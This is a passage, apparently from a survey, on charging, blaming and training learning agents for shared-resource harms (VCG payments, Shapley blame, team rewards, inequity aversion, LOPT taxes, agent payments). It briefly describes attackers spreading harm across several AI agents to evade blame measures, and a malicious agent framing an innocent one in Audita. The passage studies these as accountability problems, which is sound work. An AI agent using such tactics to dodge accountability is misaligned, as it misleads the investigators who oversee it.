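Serving agent 1 first and serving agent 2 first are tied, so the mechanism chooses between them at random. If agent 1 goes first, agent 2's value falls from a possible 80 to 20, so agent 1 pays 60. Agent 2 then pays 60 at the second step. If agent 2 goes first, agent 1's value falls from a possible 100 to 40, so agent 2 pays 60, and agent 1 then pays 60 at the second step. In both cases agent 1 keeps 40, agent 2 keeps 20, and agent 3 gets nothing and pays nothing.

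Ng and colleagues also show that if agents leave future charges out of their values, whichever agent goes first pays nothing, because the other still expects a unit at the second step and reports no loss. Agent 2 would keep 80 by going first but only 20 by going second, so it would gain by reporting 81 instead of 80 for going first, which would break the tie in its favour. Once the agents deduct future charges, each does equally well going first or second and gains nothing by misreporting its values.

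This guarantee of honesty is weaker than the one in a one-item auction. Ng and colleagues prove that an agent does best by submitting its true values if all the others do the same and every agent fully knows the environment and the mechanism. This knowledge matters because an agent's value includes its future charges, which depend on what the others will submit later. The result doesn't protect against several agents lying together. Ng and colleagues call their assumptions extreme and propose that in practice agents should learn to predict both the environment and their charges. They warn, citing earlier work, that truthfulness is harder to achieve when agents are still learning their own values.

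### Learning the charges from data

The mechanism can do the learning instead of the agents. Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, consider a single controller that takes all the actions, while the agents receive rewards, report them and pay at the end of each episode. The controller knows neither the agents' rewards nor how the state changes. It needs to learn the policy π\* that maximises total reward and, for each agent *i*, the policy π\*₋ᵢ that would be best if agent *i* did not count. The charge is again a pivot payment:

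$$p_i = V^{\pi^*_{-i}}(R_{-i}) - V^{\pi^*}(R_{-i})$$

where *R*₋ᵢ is the sum of everyone's rewards except agent *i*'s (including the controller's own) and *V* is its expected total over the episode.

The controller never runs π\*₋ᵢ, because agent *i* is present. Ordinary reinforcement learning gathers data mostly about policies that look good for the task at hand, so it would learn little about that policy. Lyu and colleagues therefore begin with a phase in which the controller ignores rewards and explores the environment widely. Afterwards it has enough data to plan for any set of agents, including sets that never occur.

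Wide exploration increases the shortfall compared with a controller that knew everything from the start. Over *T* episodes, this shortfall grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), compared with *T*^(1/2) in ordinary reinforcement learning. For a million episodes, that is 10,000 against 1,000, ignoring constant factors. Lyu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on the 2/3 exponent in general. Honesty also becomes only approximately optimal for an agent, which may gain by lying, though its average gain per episode shrinks towards zero.

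*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) drops the assumption that the environment resets after each episode. Without resets, a dishonest bidder can steer the system into a bad state, and many rounds may pass before the algorithm detects this. The algorithm changes its policy less and less often and waits after each change for the system to settle. In the long run, the mechanism is close to fully efficient and truthful with high probability.

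The proof assumes that any state can follow any other in a single step with at least some minimum probability. This may hold in some markets, but it doesn't hold for a fish stock that never recovers after a collapse. Exploring widely is also risky with such a resource, because a controller that tries every policy will eventually try overfishing. Simulation or past records would be safer sources of data.

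### When either polluter would be enough

Suppose two factories discharge waste into a bay, and either discharge alone would kill a fishery worth 100. If one factory stopped, the other would still kill the fish. A measure that removes one agent at a time therefore assigns each factory a harm of zero, although together they destroy the whole fishery.

The pivot payment can fail in the same way. If each factory gains 150 by discharging, then without factory 1's claims the others do best when factory 2 discharges and gains 150, which is also what they get with factory 1 present. Both factories therefore pay nothing, and the fishers lose everything. If each factory gains only 60, discharging is still the best outcome, with a total of 120. But without factory 1, the others would do better to keep the fish, worth 100, than to let factory 2 gain 60. Each factory then pays the difference of 40, and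 the total of 80 is still less than the 100 the fishers lose.

In traffic, too, scoring agents individually can miss harm they cause together. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) scores agents by how much they restrict one another's movements. When two agents accelerate towards a third from opposite sides, the third has no safe move left, but the other two each score zero. *HANSARD* (2026), which proposes a system for investigating incidents among AI agents, describes how an attacker could exploit this by spreading a harmful act over several agents, none of which is necessary for the harm. The system compares the harm prevented by removing all the agents together with the harm prevented by removing them one at a time. A large difference reveals this tactic but does not show how much blame each agent deserves.

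Measuring harm one agent at a time can also overstate the total. If the fish die only when both factories discharge, stopping either would save them, so each factory is assigned a harm of 100. In the factory with two perishable units, agents 1 and 2 pay 120 in total, though only agent 3 loses anything, a unit worth 60.

This excess is appropriate if the aim is to influence decisions. Each buyer should face the full 60 because it could let agent 3 have a unit by giving up its own. If the buyers split the cost and paid 30 each, an agent that valued a unit at 50 would want to buy one, and total welfare would fall by 10. The excess is a problem only when the aim is to divide a fixed loss among those who caused it, for example to decide who should compensate agent 3.

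### Splitting the blame

The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is the usual tool for dividing a loss among agents. To compute it, one corrects the agents' behaviour one by one, records how much each correction reduces the loss, and averages each agent's results over all possible orders. Suppose two factories discharge waste, either discharge alone would kill the fish, and the loss is 100. The first correction saves nothing and the second saves 100. Each factory comes second in half of the orders, so each is assigned 50. If the fish die only when both factories discharge, the first correction saves the full 100, and each factory is again assigned 50.

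The shares need not be equal. Suppose factory A could kill the fish alone, while B and C could do so only together. The fish then survive only if A and at least one of the others stop. Of the six orders in which the three factories could stop, A's stopping saves the fish in four, B's in one and C's in one, so A's share is about 67 and the others' shares are about 17 each.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this to agents with a common reward. Let Δ_S be how much the group's expected return would rise if the agents in a subset *S* switched to the best policies available to them while the rest kept theirs. The blame of agent *i* among *n* agents is

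$$\beta_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[\Delta_{S \cup \{i\}} - \Delta_S\right]$$

The sum runs over all subsets that do not contain agent *i*. The Shapley value is the only way to divide the loss so that the shares add up to the total, agents that contribute equally get equal shares, and an agent's share depends only on its contributions and never falls when they grow.

In one of their test environments, four agents each choose one of two levels at every step. The group gets +1 if at least *m* of them choose the lower level and −1 otherwise. All four always choose the upper one, so the group loses 2 per step. The total blame per step works out as follows:

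| Agents needed (*m*) | One at a time | Shapley value | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.47 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.13 |

The one-at-a-time method assigns blame totalling four times the loss when any agent could fix the problem alone, and none when the agents have to act together. The last column shows a method from Triantafyllou and colleagues, which takes the loss that each subset could have avoided, splits it equally among the members that can make a difference, and averages over all subsets. It never assigns too much blame in total but often assigns too little.

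They devised it because an agent's blame under the Shapley value can rise when it makes a good decision. For example, two boats can catch 10 tons by holding a net between them, but boat 1 has left. If boat 2 keeps holding its end, they catch nothing, and boat 2's blame is 1 out of 10. If boat 2 leaves to catch 2 tons by itself, its blame rises to 4 out of 8, because the net would now be useless even if boat 1 came back. An agent that wanted to avoid blame would therefore keep holding the net and catch nothing.

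Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this while also dividing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and assigning no blame to agents that contribute nothing. The conflict matters most if agents know how blame is assigned and adapt to it. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes this possibility in its analysis.

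The amount of computation limits the Shapley value to small groups. It needs a result for every subset of agents, and 20 agents have about a million subsets. In a Markov game, each result may require training the agents in that subset. Averaging over a random sample of the orders in which agents can join the group reduces the work but adds error. Uncertainty about the agents' policies is a further difficulty. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest giving each agent the lowest blame that fits the evidence, so that uncertainty never increases an agent's blame, but this leaves more of the loss unassigned.

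Methods that need less computation may be good enough for some purposes. *Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents and found that removing one agent at a time identified bottlenecks just as well as methods that try many combinations. This is not very surprising, because a bottleneck is an agent whose removal alone disrupts the team. The result doesn't show that removing one agent at a time can identify two agents when either would have caused the same harm without the other. The paper also found that a language model's judgments of the agents' contributions did not reliably match the effect of removing them.

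### Whose claim comes first

If each factory gains only 30 by discharging, the VCG mechanism keeps the fish alive, because 100 is more than the factories' combined 60. It then charges the fishers 60, which the factories would have gained without the fishers' claim. This is consistent with Coase's reasoning, since protecting the fishers does impose a loss on the factories. But many people would say that the fishers are owed clean water and harm nobody by insisting on it.

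Ng and colleagues find the same problem in a sale between two agents. The seller owns an item that it values at 12 and the buyer values at 10. The mechanism correctly leaves the item with the seller, but its formula treats the item as if nobody owned it, so it charges the seller 10 because the buyer would have received the item if the seller had made no claim.

One solution is to require that neither side pays when there is no sale. If the item is worth 10 to the buyer and only 6 to the seller, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10. Both gain 4, but someone outside the trade has to supply the missing 4. Another solution is for the mechanism to buy the item from the seller beforehand and then auction it, which also costs the mechanism money. Under either solution, the designer first has to decide who ought to own the item, and the measured harm depends on that decision.

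The system in *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) keeps a signed record of the messages between agents. After an accident, it replays the events without particular messages to find out which ones caused it. If either of two commands would have been enough to cause the accident on its own, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If both were necessary, each gets a degree of 1, so the degrees need not add up to 1. Finding causes in this sense is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method is fast for every large case. Audita searches exhaustively through the messages that led up to the accident.

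A malicious agent can make an innocent one look responsible. Du and Chen describe an attacker that gives a harmful command only if a certain harmless message has arrived. The accident would not have happened without the message, so its sender was a cause, with a degree of 1. For this reason, Audita counts an agent as culpable only if it also broke a duty recorded beforehand. Duties work well when people can list them in advance, as they can for warehouse robots, but agents that are still learning to fish have no such list unless someone writes one.

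### Harm beyond the horizon

A pivot payment leaves out losses that lie beyond the other agents' horizons, as with the treasure 100 steps away. In Ng and colleagues' protocol, one agent with a longer horizon would be enough for the charges to include such a loss, if that agent has a stake in what is lost. This is harder when learning happens at the level of the mechanism, because that appears to require the same horizon for every agent. Lyu and colleagues' controller, for example, does not count anything that happens after an episode ends.

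Leon and Etesami avoid a fixed horizon by using each bidder's average reward over unlimited time. This average counts a permanent loss at its full yearly size, no matter how late it begins, but a temporary loss has no effect on it. A factory that emptied the bay of fish for a thousand years would therefore owe nothing if the fish eventually came back.

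## Training agents for total welfare

A designer who controls all the agents can change their training rewards so that an agent's own reward falls when it harms others. The designer then does not have to work out how much compensation each agent owes the others.

### The team reward

With a team reward, every agent receives the same number at each step, usually the sum of all the agents' rewards:

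$$r_i^{\text{team}} = \sum_j r_j$$

A commuter who drives then loses 91 units instead of gaining 8. All agents have the same return, so none can gain at another's expense, and any joint policy that maximises total welfare is a Nash equilibrium. Worse equilibria can remain, as in the stag hunt, but they are now coordination problems.

A team reward is hard to learn from because variation in the other agents' choices obscures an agent's own effect on it. If all 100 commuters choose at random each day, one of them needs about 400 days before the difference between the average rewards for driving and walking is twice its standard error. With ten commuters and the same loss of 91 units per trip, it takes about 36 days. The time needed grows in proportion to the number of other agents, and in practice those agents change their habits in the meantime. *LOPT* (Hua, Gao and colleagues, 2023) also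 lists poor scaling to large groups among the main weaknesses of team-reward methods.

Some agents also learn to do nothing, which Peter Sunehag and colleagues described in 2017 as the "lazy agent" problem. Once one agent has learned something useful, a second agent's clumsy early attempts may get in the first agent's way and lower the team reward. The second agent then learns to stay idle, and it still receives the full team reward. Idleness does little harm in an orchard that already has too many harvesters, but it does serious harm in Clean Up, where one agent cannot clean the river alone.

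Hughes and colleagues add that agents trained on a group reward adapt to the partners they trained with, so they may cooperate badly with others.

### Centralised training with separate execution

Assigning credit is easier in training than in use, because a simulator can record what every agent sees and does. In centralised training with separate execution, the training algorithm uses all of this information, but each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. Sunehag and colleagues proposed one of the simplest such methods, value-decomposition networks, partly to deal with lazy agents. It works as follows:

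1. Each agent has its own network, which estimates a value *Q*ᵢ(*o*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ) for each of its actions *a*ᵢ, given its observations *o*ᵢ.
2. Each agent usually takes the action with its highest estimate and sometimes takes a random one.
3. The algorithm records all the observations and actions, together with the team reward *r*.
4. It adds up the estimates for the actions that the agents took.
5. It compares this sum with a target, which combines the team reward with the best estimates for the next step:

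$$\text{gap} = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i(o'_i, a'_i) - \sum_i Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

6. It adjusts all the networks together to make the gap smaller.

The total is a sum of separate terms, so the best joint action consists of each agent's own best action, and the algorithm never has to search through the joint actions. After training, the agents no longer need the team reward or one another's observations.

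This method fits the commuter example exactly, because total welfare with *m* drivers, 100 − 91*m*, is the sum of individual values if each agent assigns 1 to walking and −90 to driving. Training determines only the gap of 91 between these values, since adding a constant to one agent's estimates and subtracting it from another's leaves the sum unchanged. A difference reward produces the same gap, but this method doesn't require calculating what would have happened if a commuter had walked. The other 99 commuters' choices also no longer act as noise, because the sum accounts for them.

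The method has trouble when the value of one agent's action depends on what another does. Suppose two agents beside a polluted river collect a total of 10 apples if one cleans, 4 if both do and none if neither does. While both still choose at random, they collect an average of 7 apples when a given agent cleans and 5 when it doesn't. The best additive estimate therefore favours cleaning for both agents, and they collect 4. Further training helps if one agent stops cleaning first, but two identical networks may stop together and collect nothing. QMIX, a later method, replaces the sum with a more flexible function that must still rise with each agent's value, so it can't fit these four outcomes exactly either.

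Centralised training also needs every agent's data in one place. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* argues that a single component with access to all information makes a system fragile and hard to extend to large populations.

### Guilt and envy

Designers can also let each agent keep its own reward and add a term for how the others are doing. Such a term is called a social preference. In the simplest kind, the agent gains a little whenever the others do. Another kind, inequity aversion, depends on the differences between agents. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments often turn down unfair gains:

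$$U_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{j \neq i} \left[\alpha_i \,(r_j - r_i)^{+} + \beta_i \,(r_i - r_j)^{+}\right]$$

The superscript + means that a negative difference counts as zero. The weight αᵢ applies to being behind others, which resembles envy, and βᵢ to being ahead of them, which resembles guilt.

A commuter who drives always gets 9 units more than each person who walks. If the other 99 all walk, driving is worth 9 − 9β and walking is worth 1, so the commuter walks if β is above 8/9. But drivers feel no guilt towards other drivers, so guilt weakens as more people drive. Even with β = 1 and no envy, a commuter walks only if at most ten of the others drive. Envy makes walking even less attractive, and everyone driving remains an equilibrium.

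In a Markov game, agents receive rewards at different times, so comparing them step by step would be misleading. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals that fade:

$$e_j^t = \gamma \lambda \, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here λ controls how quickly old rewards fade, and every agent can see everyone's total. The strongest results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Such a small β can matter because a lead reduces the agent's reward at every step until it fades. If γλ were 0.97, for example, being one apple ahead of everyone would subtract about 1.7 in total, more than the apple added.

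Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Clean Up and Harvest, where ordinary A3C agents did badly. With guilt, two of the five agents in Clean Up cleaned consistently, and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped a little, but a single envious agent was enough to sustain the orchard, because it fined agents that took too much. However, the fines took away much of what the group had gained.

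A plausible explanation for the difference is that an agent with a guilt penalty can soon discover in Clean Up that cleaning gives the others more apples. In Harvest, the agent has to leave certain apples alone, and its guilt penalty depends on a layout that changes constantly, whereas a fine comes as soon as an agent takes too much.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt or envy signal, its benefit disappeared in both games. This suggests that inequity aversion worked partly by making learning easier, since it penalised agents long before the shared resource ran out. However, selfish agents could exploit those with the guilt signal, so guilt produced cooperation only when nearly every agent had it.

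### Later tests of social preferences

Hughes and colleagues let agents see one another's rewards, which is rarely possible outside a simulation. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* keeps the same social preference but has each agent learn to predict its own reward from its own experience. The agent then applies that predictor to what it sees the others do, to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

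The best version of this method beat plain PPO in Clean Up, Commons Harvest and a third game, Escape Room, where some agents must pull a lever that lowers their own reward so that the others can leave. The comparison slightly favors the method because it sets the best of several versions against a single baseline. Inequity aversion worked best when agents also estimated the others' future rewards. Without these estimates, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off, although apples will soon grow for it. In Clean Up, inequity-averse agents that used estimates produced more than those that saw the true rewards, and the worst-off agent received more than twice as much.

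Commons Harvest was the exception. Agents that saw the true rewards collected the most apples there, but one agent got nearly all of the extra apples. The estimates were also least accurate in this game, partly because the large penalty from the beam dominated what the agents learned about rewards.

*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference*, written for a 2022 conference, combined concern for the others' returns with concern for equality. Agents with both preferences collected more and shared it more evenly than inequity-averse agents in Clean Up and Harvest. Both papers used different learning algorithms from the 2018 experiment, and one test made Clean Up harder by having the cleaning beam fail half the time. The benefit of social preferences seems to hold up under these changes, but inequity aversion is not clearly the best such preference.

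Cooperation can also leave someone badly off. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* found that the most productive groups often left one agent with almost nothing. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar result for four agents trained on their collective return in Clean Up, where one agent monopolised the apples and another mostly cleaned. The agents had learned to increase the sum of their returns, as they were trained to do, so any fault lies in choosing that sum as the objective.

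### Sum, product or minimum

Suppose four agents could divide the work in Clean Up in three ways, with these hypothetical returns:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 4 cleans full-time | 50 | 40 | 30 | 5 | **125** | 300,000 | 5 |
| Agent 4 does most of the cleaning | 30 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 100 | **337,500** | 15 |
| All take equal turns | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 160,000 | **20** |

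The sum is highest when agent 4 cleans full-time, and the minimum is highest when the agents take turns. The product, known as Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, is highest for the arrangement in between. The product depends on proportional changes, so tripling agent 4's return by moving from the first arrangement to the second outweighs losses of 40, 25 and 17 percent for the others.

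All three measures belong to one family:

$$W_\rho = \left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_i R_i^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

With ρ = 1 the formula gives the average, which ranks policies in the same order as the sum. As ρ approaches 0 it ranks them in the same order as the product, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference* builds its agents' objective from a weighted version of this formula. In the formula, agents ignore inequality at ρ = 1, though the paper gives this value as 0. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* trains for α-fairness, which is another way of writing the same family of objectives. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) tests a fair objective in Clean Up with agents that differ in altruism.

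Training for the product is harder than training for the sum. Maximising it is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the returns, whose gradient is

$$\nabla \sum_i \log V_i = \sum_i \frac{\nabla V_i}{V_i}$$

An extra apple therefore counts ten times as much for an agent with an expected return of 5 as for one with an expected return of 50. The algorithm needs each agent's expected return to set these weights, and the weights change as the agents learn.

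An arrangement that is unequal in every episode can still be fair over many episodes if the agents take turns doing the job that lowers their own reward. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* provides each agent with a record of every agent's estimated returns across episodes and gives less weight to the gains of an agent that has been ahead. With this method, the agents in Escape Room shared the job of pulling the lever, which lowers the puller's reward, instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

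### Can one add up different agents' rewards?

An agent's behaviour doesn't reveal the unit of its reward, because multiplying all its rewards by ten leaves its preferred policies unchanged. It does change any comparison with other agents. If agent 4's returns in the table were ten times as large, the arrangement that scores best on each measure would switch. The sum would be highest when all take equal turns, at 260, and the minimum would be highest when agent 4 cleans full-time, at 30.

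The product would still favour the middle one, because the change multiplies every figure in its column by ten. That is an argument for the product, but its ranking of the arrangements depends on where zero lies. If all four agents received 100 more under every arrangement, the product would be highest when agent 4 cleans full-time. The measure comes from Nash's theory of bargaining, in which zero stands for what each side gets if they fail to agree. The orchard has no such natural zero, and fines can make returns negative, so that multiplying them makes no sense.

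Economists have long disagreed about comparing welfare between people. Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation can show whether one person's satisfaction is greater than another's, so adding up people's satisfaction involves a value judgement. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that, under certain assumptions about rational choice, social welfare has to be a weighted sum of individual welfare, though someone still has to choose the weights.

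In the simulated orchards, the designer makes rewards comparable across agents by giving each agent 1 for every apple. This is harmless when the agents are identical programs, but harder to justify when they act for different people, since a hungry person may need the apple more than a trader does. Having each agent estimate what it would have earned in another's place doesn't solve the problem either, because the estimate will be wrong if their preferences differ.

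### People without a reward

A team reward doesn't account for effects on anyone outside the team. In an example from Ng and colleagues, two Q-learning agents bid for 15,000 pollution permits on behalf of two oil refineries. When each agent learned from its own refinery's profit, each refinery made about 9 million dollars and a permit cost about 100 dollars. When both agents learned from the refineries' joint profit, they drove the permit price to zero and the refineries made a combined 19.49 million dollars.

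The team reward therefore raised the refineries' welfare by about 1.5 million dollars, the amount they had been paying for permits. That money was lost by the permit seller, who had no reward in the game. The cap on emissions held in both cases, but without a cap, a team of refineries would have no reason to limit the harm to people who breathe the air.

Future users of a resource have no reward in the game either, so agents trained for their own total welfare gain nothing by leaving fish for them. A designer could add an agent to represent these users, as with schoolchildren beside a road. This agent would presumably care more about the distant future than today's fishers do, and it is difficult to combine the interests of agents that differ in patience.

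### Arrow's theorem on patience

Ng and colleagues cite a result that they say implies the most patient agent is a "dictator" in any efficient system. In the last week of his life, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the result as an impossibility theorem for environmental policy. *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem* (Milgrom, 2024) completed the statement and the proof.

A finite number of agents share an environment, and each evaluates the future with a different discount factor. A policy chooses the group's action, possibly at random, based only on the current state. From any state there is some chance of moving to any other in one step. A policy is efficient if, in every state, no other policy or mixture of policies would make some agent better off without making another worse off. The theorem is that every efficient policy is the favourite of a single agent, the same one in every state.

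The proof starts from the fact that an efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of the agents' returns. Let λₙ be the weight of agent *n* and δₙ its discount factor, and let agent *m* be the most patient of those with a positive weight. Relative to agent *m*, the weight of agent *n* in decisions made *t* steps later is proportional to

$$\lambda_n \left(\frac{\delta_n}{\delta_m}\right)^t$$

With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.99 and equal weights at the start, the less patient agent's weight falls to 39 percent of the other's after 10 steps and below 1 percent after 50. In the distant future, only the more patient agent, *m*, counts. The policy depends on the state and not on the date, so it must choose the same action in a given state today as it would then. It must therefore be the policy that agent *m* prefers from the beginning.

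The dictator need not be the most patient agent, as Ng and colleagues suggest, because that agent may have a weight of zero. Milgrom prefers to read the theorem as showing that no policy can efficiently compromise between agents with different time preferences. The theorem does not predict that patient agents will take power.

The theorem depends on its conditions. If the state includes the date, a policy can favour impatient agents early and patient ones later. If some states can never lead to others, different agents can be dictators in different parts of the environment. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a fish stock that never recovers from a collapse, or an orchard where a bare patch stays bare for the rest of the episode. When several agents have the same discount factor, they can share the role of dictator, and the policy maximises a weighted sum of their returns. A team whose agents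 all have the same discount factor can therefore compromise efficiently.

Under the theorem's conditions, a representative of future users could override today's fishers. If it were the most patient agent and had any positive weight, every efficient policy for those weights would be one it liked best, and the fishers' interests would only break ties. The designer can avoid this by using one discount factor for everyone when measuring total welfare, but choosing that factor again means deciding how much the future should count.

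### Agents with different owners

The main practical objection to all these methods is that owners will not train their agents for the common good. An owner whose commuter walks for the others' sake gives up 8 units a day, whatever the others do. Hua and colleagues consider team rewards fundamentally unsuitable for self-interested agents, and Tewolde makes a similar point about moral instructions for language models.

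One reply is that many agents will have the same owner. If a company owned ten of the 100 commuters, each trip by car would give it 9 units more private benefit than a walk, but the dirty air would do 10 units of harm in total to its ten commuters. The company would gain by training them all to walk. It would still ignore the harm to the other 90 commuters, who would go on driving, so common ownership solves only part of the problem unless one owner is very large.

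Another reply is that cooperation may not require everyone to take part. A single envious agent sustained the orchard in Harvest, and its owner might accept the reward it loses by fining others if the orchard lasted longer. Guilty agents are less promising because selfish agents can exploit them, which gives an owner a reason to remove the guilt.

*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* addresses the narrower problem that competing car makers have no reason to report their vehicles' rewards. Its agents don't need those rewards, but they still receive one another's observations and actions during training. Rival companies may be no more willing to share these, and the method gives them no reason to want considerate cars.

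A government or platform operator could require owners to use certain training objectives. This would be difficult to enforce because an owner can retrain an agent after an inspection. Charging agents for harm doesn't require changing their objectives, and a payment is probably easier to check than a training objective. But an authority would also have to enforce the charges, and Ng and colleagues concede that nothing can force powerful agents to accept their mechanism outside platforms built for it.

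## Making agents pay: taxes, permits and contracts

A charge makes harmful actions less profitable but leaves the agent selfish. The toll on Pigou's narrow road does this, but setting it required knowing how much each driver delays the others. Nobody knows the equivalent figure in advance for a polluted river or an orchard, so either someone has to find the right charge by trial and error or the agents have to agree on one themselves.

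### A tax planner that learns

Hua and colleagues add one more learning agent to the game, a tax planner. They call the method Learning Optimal Pigovian Tax, or LOPT. At each step the planner observes the whole state of the game, every agent's action and reward, and the balance of a "bank" that holds unspent tax. It then chooses a tax rate θᵢ and an allowance rate δᵢ for each agent. Leaving the bank aside, agent *i* ends up with

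$$r_i - \theta_i r_i + \delta_i \sum_j \theta_j r_j$$

Suppose one agent in Clean Up picks an apple, which gives a reward of 1, while another cleans the river. At a tax rate of 40 percent, the picker keeps 0.6. If the planner gives all of the tax to the cleaner, the cleaner gets 0.4 for work that would otherwise earn no reward.

The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards. It therefore learns which tax rates lead the agents to raise total welfare, without needing data on how harmful each action is. A penalty discourages large gaps between what it collects and what it pays out. The other agents learn at the same time, each from its own after-tax reward.

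The tax that the planner is supposed to approach has a formula:

$$E_i = Q^*(s, a^*) - Q(s, a^*_{-i}, a_i)$$

Here *Q* is expected total welfare, *Q*\* is its highest possible value and *a*\* is the best joint action. The tax equals the welfare lost when agent *i* takes action *a*ᵢ while everyone else does what is best for the group. (The main text of the paper adds this amount to the agent's reward, but the proofs correctly subtract it.)

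This tax differs from Pigou's because it deducts the agent's own gain from the harm. For a commuter who drives while everyone else walks, it is 91 instead of 99. Either tax would stop the commuter, but the smaller one can be too low in other cases. Suppose a factory gains 8 by doing 10 units of harm. Total welfare falls by 2, so the formula gives a tax of 2, and the factory still gains 6 by polluting, whereas Pigou's tax of 10 would stop it.

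Hua and colleagues prove two results about their tax, the first being that suitable rates always exist, because dividing the required charge by the agent's reward gives the rate. The division fails if the reward is zero, and the rate can be very high. The lone driver earns 9, so a charge of 91 is a tax rate of more than 1,000 percent. In the experiments the planner can set rates only between 0 and 100 percent. That may still be enough to change behaviour, since a driver who pays 90 percent and gets none of it back keeps 0.9, less than the 1 from walking.

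The second result is that a planner that maximises total welfare will set charges "qualitatively equivalent" to the optimal tax. The proof is that if some agent still gained from a harmful action, other charges would produce more welfare, so the planner could not have been maximising it. The charges are therefore optimal in the sense that they remove the incentive to cause harm, even if they don't equal the harm. Both results leave out the agents' influence on one another, and neither shows that reinforcement learning will find the best planner.

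Hua and colleagues tested LOPT in Escape Room and Clean Up. In Escape Room, a player who leaves through the door gets 10, but only if enough others pull a lever, and each player who pulls it loses 1. The best total is 9 with two players, when one pulls the lever, and 8 with three, when two pull it. LOPT quickly reached these totals, while ordinary policy-gradient learners failed to. In Clean Up with two agents, LOPT came close to the best result on both maps.

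Hua and colleagues then compared LOPT with PPO and two other methods, one that rewards agents for influencing others and one that rewards curiosity, in a five-agent game of Clean Up on a much larger map. LOPT again did best. In one recorded episode, two agents harvested full-time and paid heavy taxes, while one cleaned full-time and relied on allowances. The other two did both, paying tax when they harvested and receiving allowances when they cleaned.

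These comparisons don't show that learning the tax rates is worthwhile, because none of the rival methods was a fixed tax. Sharing a fixed part of every reward had already helped seven selfish agents in Clean Up. LOPT also needs one program that sees everything, and Hua and colleagues leave a decentralised version to future work.

### Agents that pay one another

Agents may be able to manage without a tax planner if each can reward the others for helping it. But ordinary learners do poorly when they are simply given an extra action, "pay another agent", and left to learn when to use it. A payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after the recipient has learned from it, usually in later episodes. Ordinary learners judge an action by what follows in the same episode, so they count the reward they gave up but not the later benefit.

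Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, solved this by separating payments from actions. Each agent has a second neural network that looks at what the others have just done and decides how much to pay each of them. The agents play an episode and update their policies, counting the payments as part of their rewards. They then play another episode with the new policies, and each payer adjusts its payment network according to its own return in that second episode:

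$$\nabla_{\eta_i} V_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\nabla_{\eta_i} \hat{\theta}_j\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\hat{\theta}_j} V_i$$

Here ηᵢ is the parameters of agent *i*'s payment network, and θ̂ⱼ is the parameters of agent *j*'s policy after its update. The first factor is the effect of the payments on what agent *j* learns, and the second is the effect of agent *j*'s new policy on agent *i*'s return. Agent *i* still places no value on the other agents' welfare, and pays for a clean river because that lets it collect more apples.

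The payment network also loses reward for every payment it makes, but the payer's ordinary policy does not. The payments are therefore not strict transfers, in which one agent loses exactly what another gains.

The method requires the payer to know how the other agents learn. In the main version, the payer has access to their policies and update rules. In a decentralised version, it estimates their policies from their actions, but it still needs to know their observations and rewards. Agents using the decentralised version also solved Escape Room, though they learned more slowly.

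In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Yang and colleagues gave each player a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 0, and the cooperator got −3. Two agents that could pay each other learned to cooperate, and their combined reward was close to −2. When a paying agent met an ordinary learner, it paid the learner to cooperate and then defected itself, which brought the combined reward to nearly −3. A payment just above 1 makes cooperating with a defector better than defecting, so the recipient may end up hardly better off than under mutual defection.

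In Clean Up, one of two agents learned to clean the river, while the other collected nearly all the apples and paid the cleaner. The pair did almost as well as a central controller. However, the agents in this version always faced the same way, which made cleaning and harvesting simpler. *D3C* (2020) reports that an ordinary actor-critic method also did well in this version, contrary to Yang and colleagues' finding. When Hua and colleagues let the agents turn, the paying agents failed to learn efficient policies. Escape Room provides better evidence that payments help, because ordinary learners never solved it, while paying agents came close to the best total reward across 20 runs.

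Agents can also start paying for useless actions. Yang and colleagues regularly tested the harvester in Clean Up with scripted partners. Late in training, it paid one that fired the cleaning beam but missed the waste. The researchers think it may have forgotten the difference between hitting and missing, since its real partner had by then learned to clean successfully.

In this method, recipients cannot refuse a payment, and nothing restricts what an agent may pay for. Yang and colleagues leave open how to prevent agents from using payments to exploit others. For example, one fisher could pay another to drive away a third, and the first two would gain while total welfare fell.

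### Binding contracts

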